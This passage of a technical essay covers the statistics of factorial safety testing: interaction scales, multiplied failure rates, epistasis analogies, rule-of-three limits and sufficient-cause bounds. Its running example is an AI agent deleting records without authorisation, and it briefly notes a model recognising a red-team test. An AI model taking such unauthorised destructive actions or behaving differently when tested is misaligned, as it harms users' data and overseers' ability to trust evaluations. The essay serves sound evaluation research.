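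Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, dispute both sides of the original argument. They reset part of a small Qwen model in 80 random ways and retrained it each time on the same mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the retrained models fell into two groups, those that had learned the question format and those that had not. The groups remained distinct when the score was a continuous loss (p < 0.001), so the scoring scale did not create the gap between them. In simpler tasks with hundreds of training runs per model size, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

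The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. To test such jumps, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. The same checks work for interactions. If an interaction appears in exact match but not in the log-probabilities of the same answers, the score is the likely cause. If it appears in both, it needs another explanation.

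A smooth score is useful only if it tracks the outcome that matters. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Log-probability on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' accuracy. A weighted combination of token statistics, measured on worked solutions to the benchmark problems, reached 0.81. A researcher who replaces failure rates with a convenient log-probability may remove an unwanted interaction because the new score measures something else.

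### Tests of the product rule

A tester can predict how often a model gets every part right by multiplying the success rates from separate tests of each part, but only if failures on different parts of the same output are independent and no part is harder in combination than alone. An experiment can support the first condition and refute the second.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size. The generators then had to produce a small blue triangle, a combination missing from the training images. Averaging the scores for the three properties gave a smooth learning curve, while multiplying them gave a sudden rise late in training, when the generator learned the colour. This illustrates how multiplying scores can create a jump, but it does not test whether the three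 scores are independent, because the study defined accuracy as their product.

Studies of instruction following do test it, since a program can check each instruction separately and count how often a model follows all of them. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models up to ten compatible instructions for a piece of writing, or up to six for a piece of code. They predicted the rate of full success by multiplying the rates for single instructions, measured either alone or in prompts with the same number of instructions. The table gives the average error of these predictions across six models, in percentage points.

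| Source of the single-instruction rates | Writing, 5 instructions | Writing, 10 | Code, 3 | Code, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each instruction alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Each instruction among the others | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Failures within a response were therefore close to independent, but instructions were harder to follow when given together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code below a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, and 2% of the time when there were five others. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the instruction's success rate alone, whatever scale they used. A logistic regression on the number of instructions did about as well as the better product rule, with errors of 2 to 6 points, but it was fitted to prompts with several instructions.

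*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The study covered 15 models, 36 kinds of constraint and up to 12 constraints at once. Failures on pairs of constraints had an average correlation of only 0.067, and the largest correlations were between constraints that depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. Constraints again became harder in combination. The average pass rate for a single constraint was about 72% when it stood alone and was multiplied by 0.922 with each constraint added.

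Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate multiplicatively, but the pooled figures look very different from a simple product. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. A simple product would predict 0.407 to the eighth power, or 0.08%, which is about 70 times lower than the observed rate.

Much of the gap probably comes from pooling strong and weak models. If one model passes each constraint 70% of the time and another 10%, their average is 40%. The first passes all eight in 5.8% of cases and the second almost never does, so the pooled success rate is 2.9%, while 0.4 to the eighth power is 0.07%. Small correlations also add up across eight constraints, even when each pair is nearly independent. In a beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model correlated yes/no outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the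 chance of passing all eight from 0.07% to 0.44%.

Vasileva's own comparison with independence is also flawed. Models beat the independent prediction by 26 points even when there is only one constraint, and so nothing to combine. This is probably because the prediction uses each constraint's pass rate averaged over prompts with any number of constraints, which is too low for prompts with few. A fair test needs pass rates for the same model with the same number of constraints, as in the better version of Harada and colleagues' rule.

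*SWE-IF* (2025) found a similar decline in coding tasks, where most advanced models followed every instruction less than half the time once there were three or more. It attributes the decline to the success rates for individual instructions multiplying together. But a steep decline is weak evidence that the successes are independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on the overall success rate that hold however the steps are correlated. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed together between 50% and 95% of the time. Independence predicts 60%, which is within that range.

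The success rate of a chain of steps equals the product of the steps' success rates if each step is measured only on runs where all earlier steps were correct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) warns that these rates may differ from the rates for the same steps tested separately. The product rule is therefore guaranteed to hold only for rates measured within the chain.

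### Grammar experiments measured in surprisal

Linguists have run factorial experiments on token probabilities since at least 2018. They measure surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word in its context, usually in bits. One more bit means the word was half as probable. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) used a two-by-two design to test whether models had learned that a question word such as "what" (the filler) goes with a missing object later in the sentence (the gap). The surprisals in the following example are invented.

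| Sentence | Filler | Gap | Surprisal of "before noon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef knows that the guest devoured the soup before noon. | No | No | 6 bits |
| The chef knows what the guest devoured the soup before noon. | Yes | No | 8 bits |
| The chef knows that the guest devoured before noon. | No | Yes | 11 bits |
| The chef knows what the guest devoured before noon. | Yes | Yes | 9 bits |

The interaction is the filler's effect without a gap minus its effect with one, or (8 − 6) − (9 − 11) = 4 bits. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) measures surprisal on a phrase after the gap, so that the words are the same in all four cells, and reports that about 4 bits is typical in simple sentences.

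Here the filler makes the phrase more surprising without a gap and less surprising with one, so no increasing change of scale can remove the interaction. The theory predicts this reversal because fillers and gaps require each other. But a positive interaction alone doesn't prove that a model has learned both requirements, since nearly all of a 4-bit interaction could come from just one of the filler's two effects. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) therefore reports the two effects separately.

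The results of experiments on "islands" depend more on the scale. Islands are positions, such as the inside of a relative clause, where the grammar does not allow a gap to pair with a filler outside. Researchers usually test whether the filler-gap interaction is smaller inside an island than outside it, which is a three-way interaction. If the filler-gap interaction drops from 4 bits outside to 1 bit inside, that difference might disappear on another scale, particularly if sentences with islands are more surprising overall. A stricter criterion, described in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), does not depend on the scale. It requires a filler to have no effect on the surprisal at a gap inside an island.

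Surprisal is a natural scale for these experiments because it adds over the words of a phrase. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019), for example, sums the interaction over a whole clause. But as *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cautions, surprisal may not reflect a model's internal representations, and the softmax normalizing sum affects it even when the factors' effects on the raw scores are additive.

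### From the probability of a text to a failure rate

Many different texts usually count as the same failure. The model in the database example could delete a record with any of several commands, and the failure rate is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose there are two commands, each with a probability of 1%. Time pressure multiplies only the first command's probability by five, and a long context multiplies only the second's by five. Neither command has an interaction in log-probability. The total failure rate is 2% with neither factor, 6% with one factor and 10% with both, which is additive in percentage points but has an interaction of −0.59 in log-probability. An experimenter who scored only one of the commands would choose the wrong scale for the failure rate and miss the effect of one factor.

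Averaging is also a problem, because the average of logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and a change to the prompt moves these chances to 99% and 5%. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 52%, but the average log-probability falls, from the equivalent of 50% to the equivalent of 22%. The direction of even a single effect therefore depends on which average is used. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo swap one average for the other in deriving their formula for exact match, and joke that this step "would make most mathematicians cry".

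Models that reason before they answer make the problem worse. The probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning text the model wrote first, so the failure rate is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. Suppose 20% of reasoning texts conclude that a deletion is urgent, after which the model deletes the record 99% of the time. After the other 80%, it deletes the record 0.1% of the time. The failure rate is 19.9%, but averaging the log-probability of deletion over the same texts and converting back gives 0.4%.

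To estimate the failure rate from token probabilities, a tester has to sample many reasoning texts in every cell, average the probabilities of failure, and only then apply a logarithm or any other scale. The final probability after one fixed reasoning text measures only the chance of failure given that text. If time pressure acts by changing the reasoning, holding the reasoning fixed removes most of its effect, along with any interaction that arises through the reasoning.

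## High-order interactions produced by a nonlinear scale

A nonlinear scale can create only one interaction between two factors, but it can create 26 among five: ten two-way, ten three-way, five four-way and one five-way. A researcher who finds many of these might conclude that a failure depends on a complicated combination of conditions, even if each factor has a fixed effect on another scale, regardless of the others.

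### Where the product terms come from

The exponential function is the simplest case. Suppose three factors multiply the failure rate by r1, r2 and r3, so that their effects add in log failure probability. With x1, x2 and x3 coded 0 or 1 as in a logistic regression, the first factor multiplies the rate by 1 + c1x1, where c1 = r1 − 1, and the failure rate is

p = p000(1 + c1x1)(1 + c2x2)(1 + c3x3).

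Multiplying out the brackets gives

p = p000(1 + c1x1 + c2x2 + c3x3 + c1c2x1x2 + c1c3x1x3 + c2c3x2x3 + c1c2c3x1x2x3).

Every term with two or more x's is an interaction on the probability scale. If the baseline rate is 0.1% and each of three factors multiplies it by five, each c is 4. Each factor alone then adds 0.4 percentage points, each two-way interaction adds 1.6, and the three-way interaction adds 6.4. With all three factors the rate is 12.5%, more than half of it from the three-way term. Higher-order terms are larger whenever each factor more than doubles the rate.

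The logistic curve has no such neat factorisation, but a Taylor series shows the same thing. Write F for the curve, u for the baseline log-odds and s for the sum b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x3 of the factors' effects. Then, for small effects,

F(u + s) = F(u) + F′(u)s + F″(u)s²/2 + F‴(u)s³/6 + …

Squaring s produces products of two x's, and cubing it produces products of three. The compression formula for two factors uses the second derivative, and the three-way interaction similarly uses the third. To a first approximation, it is b1b2b3F‴(u). The third derivative of the logistic curve is p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²), which is positive below a failure rate of 21%, negative between 21% and 79%, and positive above 79%. Only polynomials have derivatives that are all zero beyond some order. The exponential and logistic curves are not polynomials, so both can turn additive effects into interactions of every order.

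### Five factors that add in log-odds

Suppose the odds of failure are 1 to 10,000 with no factors present, and each of five factors multiplies the odds by six. The factors combine to form 32 cells, and the failure rate in each cell depends only on how many factors are present. The last column of the table gives the effect of one factor alone, then the two-way interaction measured from the baseline cell, and so on up to the five-way interaction.

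| Factors present | Cells | Failure rate | Chance of no failures in 100 runs | Term of that order, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 99% | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0.06% | 94% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.36% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.1% | 12% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 11.5% | below 0.001% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 43.7% | practically 0 | 4.2 |

The factors do not interact in log-odds, but a tester could easily conclude that the failure needs at least three of them. A tester who adds the factors one at a time, with 100 runs at each step, has a 57% chance of seeing the first failure when the third factor is added. With 100 runs in each of the 32 cells, the 16 cells with up to two factors would produce about four failures in total, and the other 16 about 122. The tester could easily dismiss the four as flukes. Whether some individual runs need several factors at once is a separate question.

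In this example, the counts would mislead the tester, but a significance test would not. With 100 runs per cell, the five-way interaction of 4.2 points has a standard error of 10 points, so the experiment has little chance of detecting it.

### Three meanings of "order"

People who call a failure "third-order" may mean different things, and the five-factor example gives a different answer for each.

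The order of interaction can mean the order of the highest interaction term that isn't zero. That is the five-way term when failure rates are measured in percentage points, but no interaction term is needed when they are measured in log-odds.

Another measure is the share of variance by order, which is how much of the variation among the 32 failure rates each order of effect explains. In percentage points, main effects account for 49% of the variance, two-way interactions for 37%, three-way for 12%, four-way for 1.5% and the five-way interaction for 0.03%. By this measure, the failure looks mostly first- and second-order. In log-odds, main effects account for all of the variance.

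The last is the number of factors present when failures first appear. This doesn't depend on the scale, because a count of zero is zero on every scale, but it does depend on the number of runs. If the tester adds factors one at a time, the first failure is most likely to appear at the fourth factor with 10 runs per step, the third with 100, and the second with 1,000.

Shares of variance can also make a high-order failure look simple. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) gives a two-factor example in which the outcome is 1 when both factors are present and 0 otherwise. Relative to the baseline cell, where both factors are absent, neither factor has an effect alone and the interaction is 1. When effects are instead averaged over all four cells, both main effects and the interaction have coefficients of 1/4, so the main effects account for two-thirds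 of the variance. With five factors and a failure that occurs only when all five are present, the five-way term accounts for only 3% of the variance. A tiny share for the highest-order term is therefore weak evidence that a failure can occur without some of its conditions.

This is an extreme case of a general limit. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai, 2023) uses an uncertainty principle to show that no short list of interaction terms can describe a table whose large values sit in a few cells. An additive table passed through a curve such as the exponential ends up with its large values in a few cells, so it then needs many interaction terms. A table of rare failures has the same pattern when most cells are near zero and a few are not.

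### Interactions between mutations

Geneticists face the same problem when they run factorial experiments on mutations. Each mutation is a factor, each combination is a cell, and the outcome is a measurement such as growth rate or how tightly a protein binds its target. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and several groups had reported epistasis among three, four or five mutations at once.

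Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, asked how much of the high-order interaction between mutations came from the measurement scale. They simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the totals through a gently flattening curve. When they analyzed the result in the ordinary way, they found interactions up to the fourth order, including one that appeared specific to mutations one, two, four and five.

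To separate the two sources, they plotted each observed value against the sum of the mutations' average effects. A nonlinear scale makes the whole plot curve, while specific interactions scatter individual points around that curve. They fitted a power function to the curve, used it to linearize the measurements, and then estimated the interactions. In a simulation with both a nonlinear scale and specific interactions, the estimated interactions had an R² of 0.93 with the true values, compared with 0.24 when they ignored the nonlinearity.

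They then reanalysed seven published datasets, each covering the combinations of five or six mutations. The outcomes were the fitness of bacteria and a fungus, the growth of yeast, and the binding of a protein to DNA. Five of the seven had a curved scale. In a dataset on antibiotic resistance, two large pairwise interactions nearly vanished after the correction, and six of the 27 interactions changed sign. The researchers who produced that dataset had introduced the curve when they ranked the bacteria by resistance and assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution.

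High-order epistasis remained after the correction, which surprised Sailer and Harms. All seven datasets still had at least one significant interaction of the fourth order or higher, and interactions of three or more mutations accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%. Other researchers had already reported high-order epistasis in all seven datasets, so these datasets may not be typical. The simple power function used in the correction can't flatten at both ends, so a dataset with a floor and a ceiling could still contain false interactions afterward.

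Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, allowed for both limits by fitting an S-shaped link function with an adjustable floor and ceiling at the same time as the effects of the mutations. Their 20 datasets covered antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others, and each had between 32 and 160,000 possible variants. The table gives the median share of variance that each model predicted in variants left out of the fit.

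| Effects in the model | Without the S-shaped link | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Single sites | 59% | 92% |
| Single sites and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Single sites, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

The link helped most where most variants were at a limit. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the 65,536 possible variants were at the floor, and the link raised the share of variation explained by single-site effects from 1% to 97%. That dataset resembles a safety evaluation in which almost every cell has no failures. Park and colleagues also checked that the link doesn't absorb real interactions. They simulated proteins with only three-way effects and an S-shaped scale, and the models with single-site and pairwise effects explained none of the variation, as they should.

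Interactions can remain even on a better scale. *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* (2025) modelled how often flower-bearing shoots branch in plants with different combinations of mutations. Adding the mutations' effects explained 46% of the deviance (a measure of variation suited to counts), and multiplying them explained 59%. Allowing pairwise interactions on the multiplicative scale raised this to 83% and improved predictions for seasons left out of the fit.

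### The dispute over the protein results

Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the 20 protein datasets, raised two objections to an early version of the analysis that also apply to failure rates. They argued that an interaction can be real and important without explaining much variance. In their simulation, three-way terms had the same total size as the pairwise and single effects, but including them barely improved the fit. Earlier work also supports the point that small shares of variance can matter. When Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, computationally removed high-order terms from measured datasets, the paths that evolution could take changed substantially.

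Dupic and colleagues also argued that a fitted curve can hide real interactions. They simulated twelve sites with additive effects, four pairwise interactions and no nonlinear scale. When they plotted the simulated values against the predictions of an additive model, the plot was still curved, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the curve for a limit of the measuring instrument. Many of the protein datasets record binding energies, which should add for physical reasons, so they saw little justification for using a nonlinear scale. They recommended measuring the instrument's own curve where possible.

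Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, replied that instruments have limits even when their output is an energy, and that many of the large high-order terms were noise. A five-way interaction measured from a baseline cell combines 32 measurements, whose errors accumulate. In the paper's simulation, the true five-way effects were all zero, but the estimates were larger than any lower-order effect.

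The two sides are partly answering different questions. The share of variance predicted in held-out variants is the better guide for estimating untested combinations, and the S-shaped link did very well on it. But a model can explain nearly all the variance and still completely miss one dangerous cell among thousands, so this measure is a poor guide to whether such a cell exists. The objection about hidden interactions is most serious in small experiments, which have too few cells to distinguish a nonlinear scale from a few interactions.

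### Interactions that follow from the order of the cells

Another approach uses only the order of the cells, which no increasing scale can change. Brookes and colleagues trained models to rank sequences correctly rather than predict their values. In a noise-free simulation with a steep exponential scale, this recovered the hidden function almost perfectly. They found this somewhat surprising, because many different functions produce the same ranking.

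Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017) prove in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* that some rank orders imply a high-order interaction whatever the scale. To illustrate this with invented failure rates, suppose that a second agent sometimes shares the work in the database example.

| | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure nor long context | 5% | 12% |
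| Time pressure | 20% | 10% |
| Long context | 18% | 8% |
| Both | 25% | 40% |

The formula for a three-way interaction adds the values for cells with an odd number of factors and subtracts the values for cells with an even number. The second agent counts as a factor, so the 40% cell has three factors and is odd. From the highest rate to the lowest, the cells are odd, even, odd, odd, odd, even, even, even. Even cells do not outnumber odd ones at any point in this list. Whenever this is true, the three-way interaction is positive on every strictly increasing scale. If odd cells do not outnumber even ones at any point, the interaction is negative on every such scale.

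The proof pairs the first odd cell with the first even one, the second with the second, and so on. Here the pairs are 40% and 25%, 20% and 10%, 18% and 8%, and 12% and 5%. If g is the scale, the interaction is

[g(40%) − g(25%)] + [g(20%) − g(10%)] + [g(18%) − g(8%)] + [g(12%) − g(5%)].

The odd cell has the higher rate in every pair, so all four differences are positive on any increasing scale. They sum to 42 percentage points, or 3.38 in log-odds. If the odd cell had the higher rate in some pairs and the lower rate in others, stretching the scale at one point would make the interaction positive and stretching it at another would make it negative.

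Of the 40,320 possible orders of eight cells, 40% imply a three-way interaction. For n factors, the share that imply an n-way interaction is 2/(2^(n−1) + 1), which is 12% for five factors. These figures treat all orders as equally likely, but testers often choose factors because they might cause failures, and such factors will often all raise the failure rate. If every factor raises the failure rate in every setting, the order can never imply a three-way interaction. The cell with all three factors then has the highest rate, and the next two places must go to cells with two factors, because a cell with one factor ranks below both of the two-factor cells that contain it. Cells with an odd number of factors are therefore ahead after the first place but behind after the third, whereas an order implies a three-way interaction only if either the odd or the even cells never fall behind. Under the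 same condition, the argument applies to the highest-order interaction among any number of factors, so some increasing scale can always remove it.

Additivity can still fail on every scale in such an experiment. *Rank orders and signed interactions in evolutionary biology* (Crona, 2020) gives eight values. Multiplied by ten and read as failure rates, they run from 10% with no factors to 13% with all three. Adding any factor always raises the rate. The first factor alone gives 11.0% and the second alone 11.2%, but with the third factor also present, the first gives 12.2% and the second 11.9%. If the effects were additive on some scale, replacing the second factor with the first would change the rate in the same direction whether or not the third was present. The factors must therefore interact on every scale, although the order of the rates doesn't show that the three-way term is responsible.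 Only 96 of the 40,320 possible orders of the eight rates are compatible with additive effects.

Sampling error makes the order of the cells uncertain, but some orders are more robust than others. Crona and colleagues applied their rule to eight combinations of three HIV mutations and found a positive three-way interaction. Only one swap of neighbours in the ranking would have overturned this conclusion, but the difference between those two combinations was not significant (p = 0.47), so they recommended measuring it again. For three mutations in a malaria parasite, the order differed somewhat between the three highest doses of a drug but implied a negative three-way interaction at each. In the example with two agents, the conclusion depends only on the four comparisons within rows. With 100 runs per cell and these observed rates, all four would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, which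 is enough if the tester predicted their directions beforehand.

Even an interaction that no scale can remove doesn't prove that factors affect each other inside the system. Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, treat an interaction as the error left by an additive model and recommend replacing that model with a model of the mechanism. They describe three mutations in a protein that switches on a gene. Each mutation adds a fixed amount to the gene's maximum output and multiplies the protein's sensitivity by a fixed amount. The mutations don't interact in their effects on either quantity, but the measured output has a three-way interaction. A good fit would prove little with eight parameters and only eight measurements, so they suggest repeating the measurements at eight doses of the activating chemical, which gives 64 measurements for the same eight parameters.

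A failure with two stages can behave similarly. Suppose the model fails only if it loses track of the rule, which has a 10% chance, and then decides not to ask, which has an 80% chance. The failure rate is then 8%. One factor adds 10 points to the first chance and subtracts 20 points from the second, raising the failure rate to 12%. Another factor adds 40 points to the first chance only, raising the rate to 40%. With both factors, each chance is 60% and the rate is 36%. The interaction is non-removable because the first factor raises the failure rate on its own but lowers it when the second factor is present. Yet the first factor changes each stage's chance by the same number of points with or without the second factor.

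## Failures that require several conditions at once

A tester who reports that a model deletes records only under time pressure, in a long context and without a reviewer could mean any of three things:

- There is an interaction: on some scale, the three-way term is not zero.
- All three conditions are necessary: the failure rate is zero in every cell that lacks one of them.
- The conditions are a joint cause: some individual runs fail with all three present and would not have failed if any one had been missing.

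Interaction and necessity concern failure rates, while joint causation concerns individual runs. If all three conditions are necessary and the model sometimes fails when they hold, the conditions also interact and jointly cause failures. Every failing run requires all three conditions, and the three-way interaction term is g(p111) − g(0), which is positive on every strictly increasing scale g with a finite value at zero. But neither interaction nor joint causation implies that the conditions are necessary, and either can occur without the other.

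For example, suppose 10% of runs fail whenever at least one of the three conditions holds, and the other 90% never fail. The failure rate is 0% with no conditions and 10% in the other seven combinations, so the three-way interaction is 10 − 30 + 30 − 0 = 10 points, even though any one condition is enough to make those runs fail. Berrington de González and Cox call the word "interaction" unfortunate in some ways, because effects can be non-additive without any synergism.

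### No failures in n runs

It is hard to show that a condition is necessary for a failure, because a test with no failures is consistent with a low failure rate as well as a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

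After 100 runs without a failure the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. A company that runs the database task 10,000 times a month could therefore have 30 unauthorised deletions a month under conditions that produced none in 1,000 test runs.

Observing n runs without a failure also does little to distinguish a rate of zero from one well below 1/n. A hundred runs without a failure are only 1.1 times as likely at a true rate of zero as at 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts. A clean result on it is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. These figures assume roughly independent trials. Kaur notes that extra prompts can reveal only a limited amount if a model recognises the test and follows one strategy throughout.

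A single correctly scored failure, by contrast, disproves necessity. In the five-factor example, where each factor multiplies the odds of failure by six, 1,600 runs with at most two factors produce about four failures. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one run in 400 would also produce about four, so it's worth reading those transcripts and repeating the runs before drawing a conclusion.

Removing one factor at a time from the full set is a much better way to test whether all five are necessary than adding them one by one. Each of the five cells with four factors has a failure rate of 11.5%, so 100 runs in any of them would produce about 11 failures and show that the missing factor was not necessary. If no factor prevents failures, these cells also have the highest failure rates of all the incomplete combinations, so the others do not need to be tested.

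If no failures are observed after a factor is removed, this is evidence that removing it greatly reduces the failure rate, but it doesn't show that the factor is necessary for failure. For example, suppose a model fails in 20 of 100 runs with every condition present and in none of 100 runs without time pressure. This suggests that removing time pressure lowers the failure rate from around 20% to below about 3%.

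Limits from separate tests can't be multiplied either, unless the failures are independent. Suppose a deletion goes through only if the model and a separate filter both fail, and each has passed 100 tests on its own. Each then has a failure limit of 3%, and multiplying the two gives 0.09%, which is too low if the model and filter tend to fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume independence. In this example, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, the same limit that 200 clean tests of the whole system would give.

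### Sufficient causes

The theory of joint causes comes from epidemiology, where Kenneth Rothman proposed that a disease has one or more sufficient causes. Each is a set of conditions that together guarantee the disease, but would no longer do so if any one were missing. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses his example that drinking contaminated water is not sufficient to cause cholera, because other factors must also be present.

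The same outcomes can fit several lists of sufficient causes, an ambiguity that *Unraveling Causality* treats as a fundamental issue in linking causes to outcomes. If runs fail under time pressure regardless of context length, the simplest list has one entry, time pressure. A list with two entries, "time pressure and long context" and "time pressure and short context", describes the same outcomes. The second list combines time pressure with context length even though context length makes no difference.

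In *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, VanderWeele and Robins (2008) say that two conditions have a sufficient-cause interaction only if every list of sufficient causes that fits the outcomes includes a cause containing both conditions. With two factors, this means at least one run fails with both factors but would not fail with either alone.

Failure rates can prove that such runs exist. Of the runs that fail with both factors, a share of at most p10 would also fail with time pressure alone, and at most p01 would also fail with a long context alone. The remaining runs fail with both factors and with neither alone, so their share is at least

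p11 − p10 − p01.

This step uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances.

In the database example, at least 21.5 − 5 − 5 = 11.5% of runs fail only when both factors are present. Out of 1,000 runs, 215 fail with both factors. At most 50 of these would fail with time pressure alone and at most 50 with a long context alone, so at least 115 need both. More than half of the 215 failures therefore have a joint cause, even though the effects add exactly in log-odds. The calculation uses percentages because it counts runs, and converting the rates to log-odds doesn't change how many runs need both factors.

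*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) also gives conditions for runs that fail only when both factors are present. This excludes the odd case of a run that fails with neither factor, succeeds with either one alone, and fails with both.

| Runs counted | Assumption about direction | Minimum share | Database example |
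|---|---|---|---|
| Fail with both, not with either alone | None | p11 − p10 − p01 | 11.5% |
| Fail with both and in no other cell | None | p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 | 10.5% |
| Fail with both and in no other cell | Neither factor ever prevents a failure | p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 | 12.5% |

If neither factor ever prevents a failure, the runs that fail without either factor also fail in both single-factor cells. Subtracting p10 and p01 removes these runs twice, so the last formula adds p00 back. The result is the ordinary interaction in percentage points. A positive interaction on that scale therefore proves a joint cause, but only if neither time pressure nor a long context would have prevented a deletion in any run. This condition is much stronger than requiring each factor to raise the failure rate on average.

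With 100 runs per cell, the estimated minimum of 11.5% has a standard error of 5.1 points and a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 3%.

Even perfect measurements of the failure rates don't determine the exact share of runs that need both factors to fail. If neither factor ever prevents a failure, that share is between 12.5% and 16.5% in the database example, depending on how many runs would fail with either factor alone. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) sort individuals into 16 types by their outcomes under the four combinations of two exposures in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*. Only six types remain if neither exposure ever prevents the outcome, but the rates still don't determine how common each type is.

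They use a second outcome, which may appear later, to fill the gap. Among smokers exposed to asbestos, they attribute 71% of lung cancer cases to the combination. The rates VanderWeele and Knol use for these exposures give a minimum of 64% by the union bound, if the groups were otherwise comparable.

Two factors can jointly cause an outcome even if no mechanism combines them. VanderWeele and Richardson give an example with two proteins, either of which is enough to block a trait. Each of two gene variants stops the production of one protein, so the trait appears only in people with both variants, even though the variants never act together. Likewise, if either of two safeguards is enough to prevent a failure, two factors that each disable a different safeguard would jointly cause it. An engineer could then prevent the failure by protecting either safeguard, without looking for a mechanism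 that combines the factors.

### What a run would have done under another prompt

The union bound assumes that each run has a definite outcome under every setting, including the settings it wasn't run under. VanderWeele and Richardson also assume that one individual's outcome doesn't depend on the settings given to others. Separate runs of a language model normally meet this requirement, though runs of agents that share a memory file might not.

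At temperature 0, benchmark items have definite outcomes in principle, so a tester can run every item in all four cells and count those that fail only when both factors are present, instead of relying on a bound. In the three invented benchmarks with different spreads of difficulty, these items make up 10%, 40% and 2% of the total. The union bound gives −5%, 33% and −43%, so it detects the joint cause only in the benchmark where it is common, and a zero or negative value doesn't show whether a joint cause exists.

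When text is sampled, it is hard to say what the same run would have produced under another prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that ordinary text generation does not specify which token the sampler (the step that picks each token at random) would have picked if the probabilities had been different. Reusing the random seed does not solve this if the two inputs differ in length.

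The Gumbel-Max method makes it possible to replay a model's random choices after a change of prompt. The sampler draws a random number for each possible token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, adds it to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Reusing the same numbers with the changed prompt gives one definite new text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers suitable numbers for an existing text, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the approach to produce altered versions of student writing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that when models shared random numbers, comparisons between them needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

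However, many other samplers produce the same token probabilities as Gumbel-Max, and Chatzi and colleagues point out that they can give different answers about what would have happened. Suppose one token determines whether the model deletes the record. These three samplers all produce the failure rates in the database example.

| Sampler | Runs that fail with both factors but with neither alone |
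|---|---|
| Gumbel-Max with the same random numbers in every cell | 16.5% |
| Independent random numbers in each cell | 19.4% |
| One designed so that each factor alone makes different runs fail, all of which also fail with both | 11.5% |

With two tokens, Gumbel-Max is equivalent to comparing one random number with the failure rate. Every run that fails at 5% therefore also fails at 21.5%, and the share is the difference, 16.5%. With independent random numbers, the share is 0.215 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19.4%. The exact share depends partly on the convention, so measuring the failure rates more precisely would not determine it. The minimum of 11.5% holds under any convention that gives each run a definite outcome.

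Another option is to accept that a run's outcome is random under each setting. VanderWeele and Robins (2012) extend the theory this way in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* and show that the same conditions on the rates still establish a sufficient-cause interaction. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) explains that VanderWeele and Robins attach a random variable to each set of conditions, which determines whether that set is sufficient on a given occasion.

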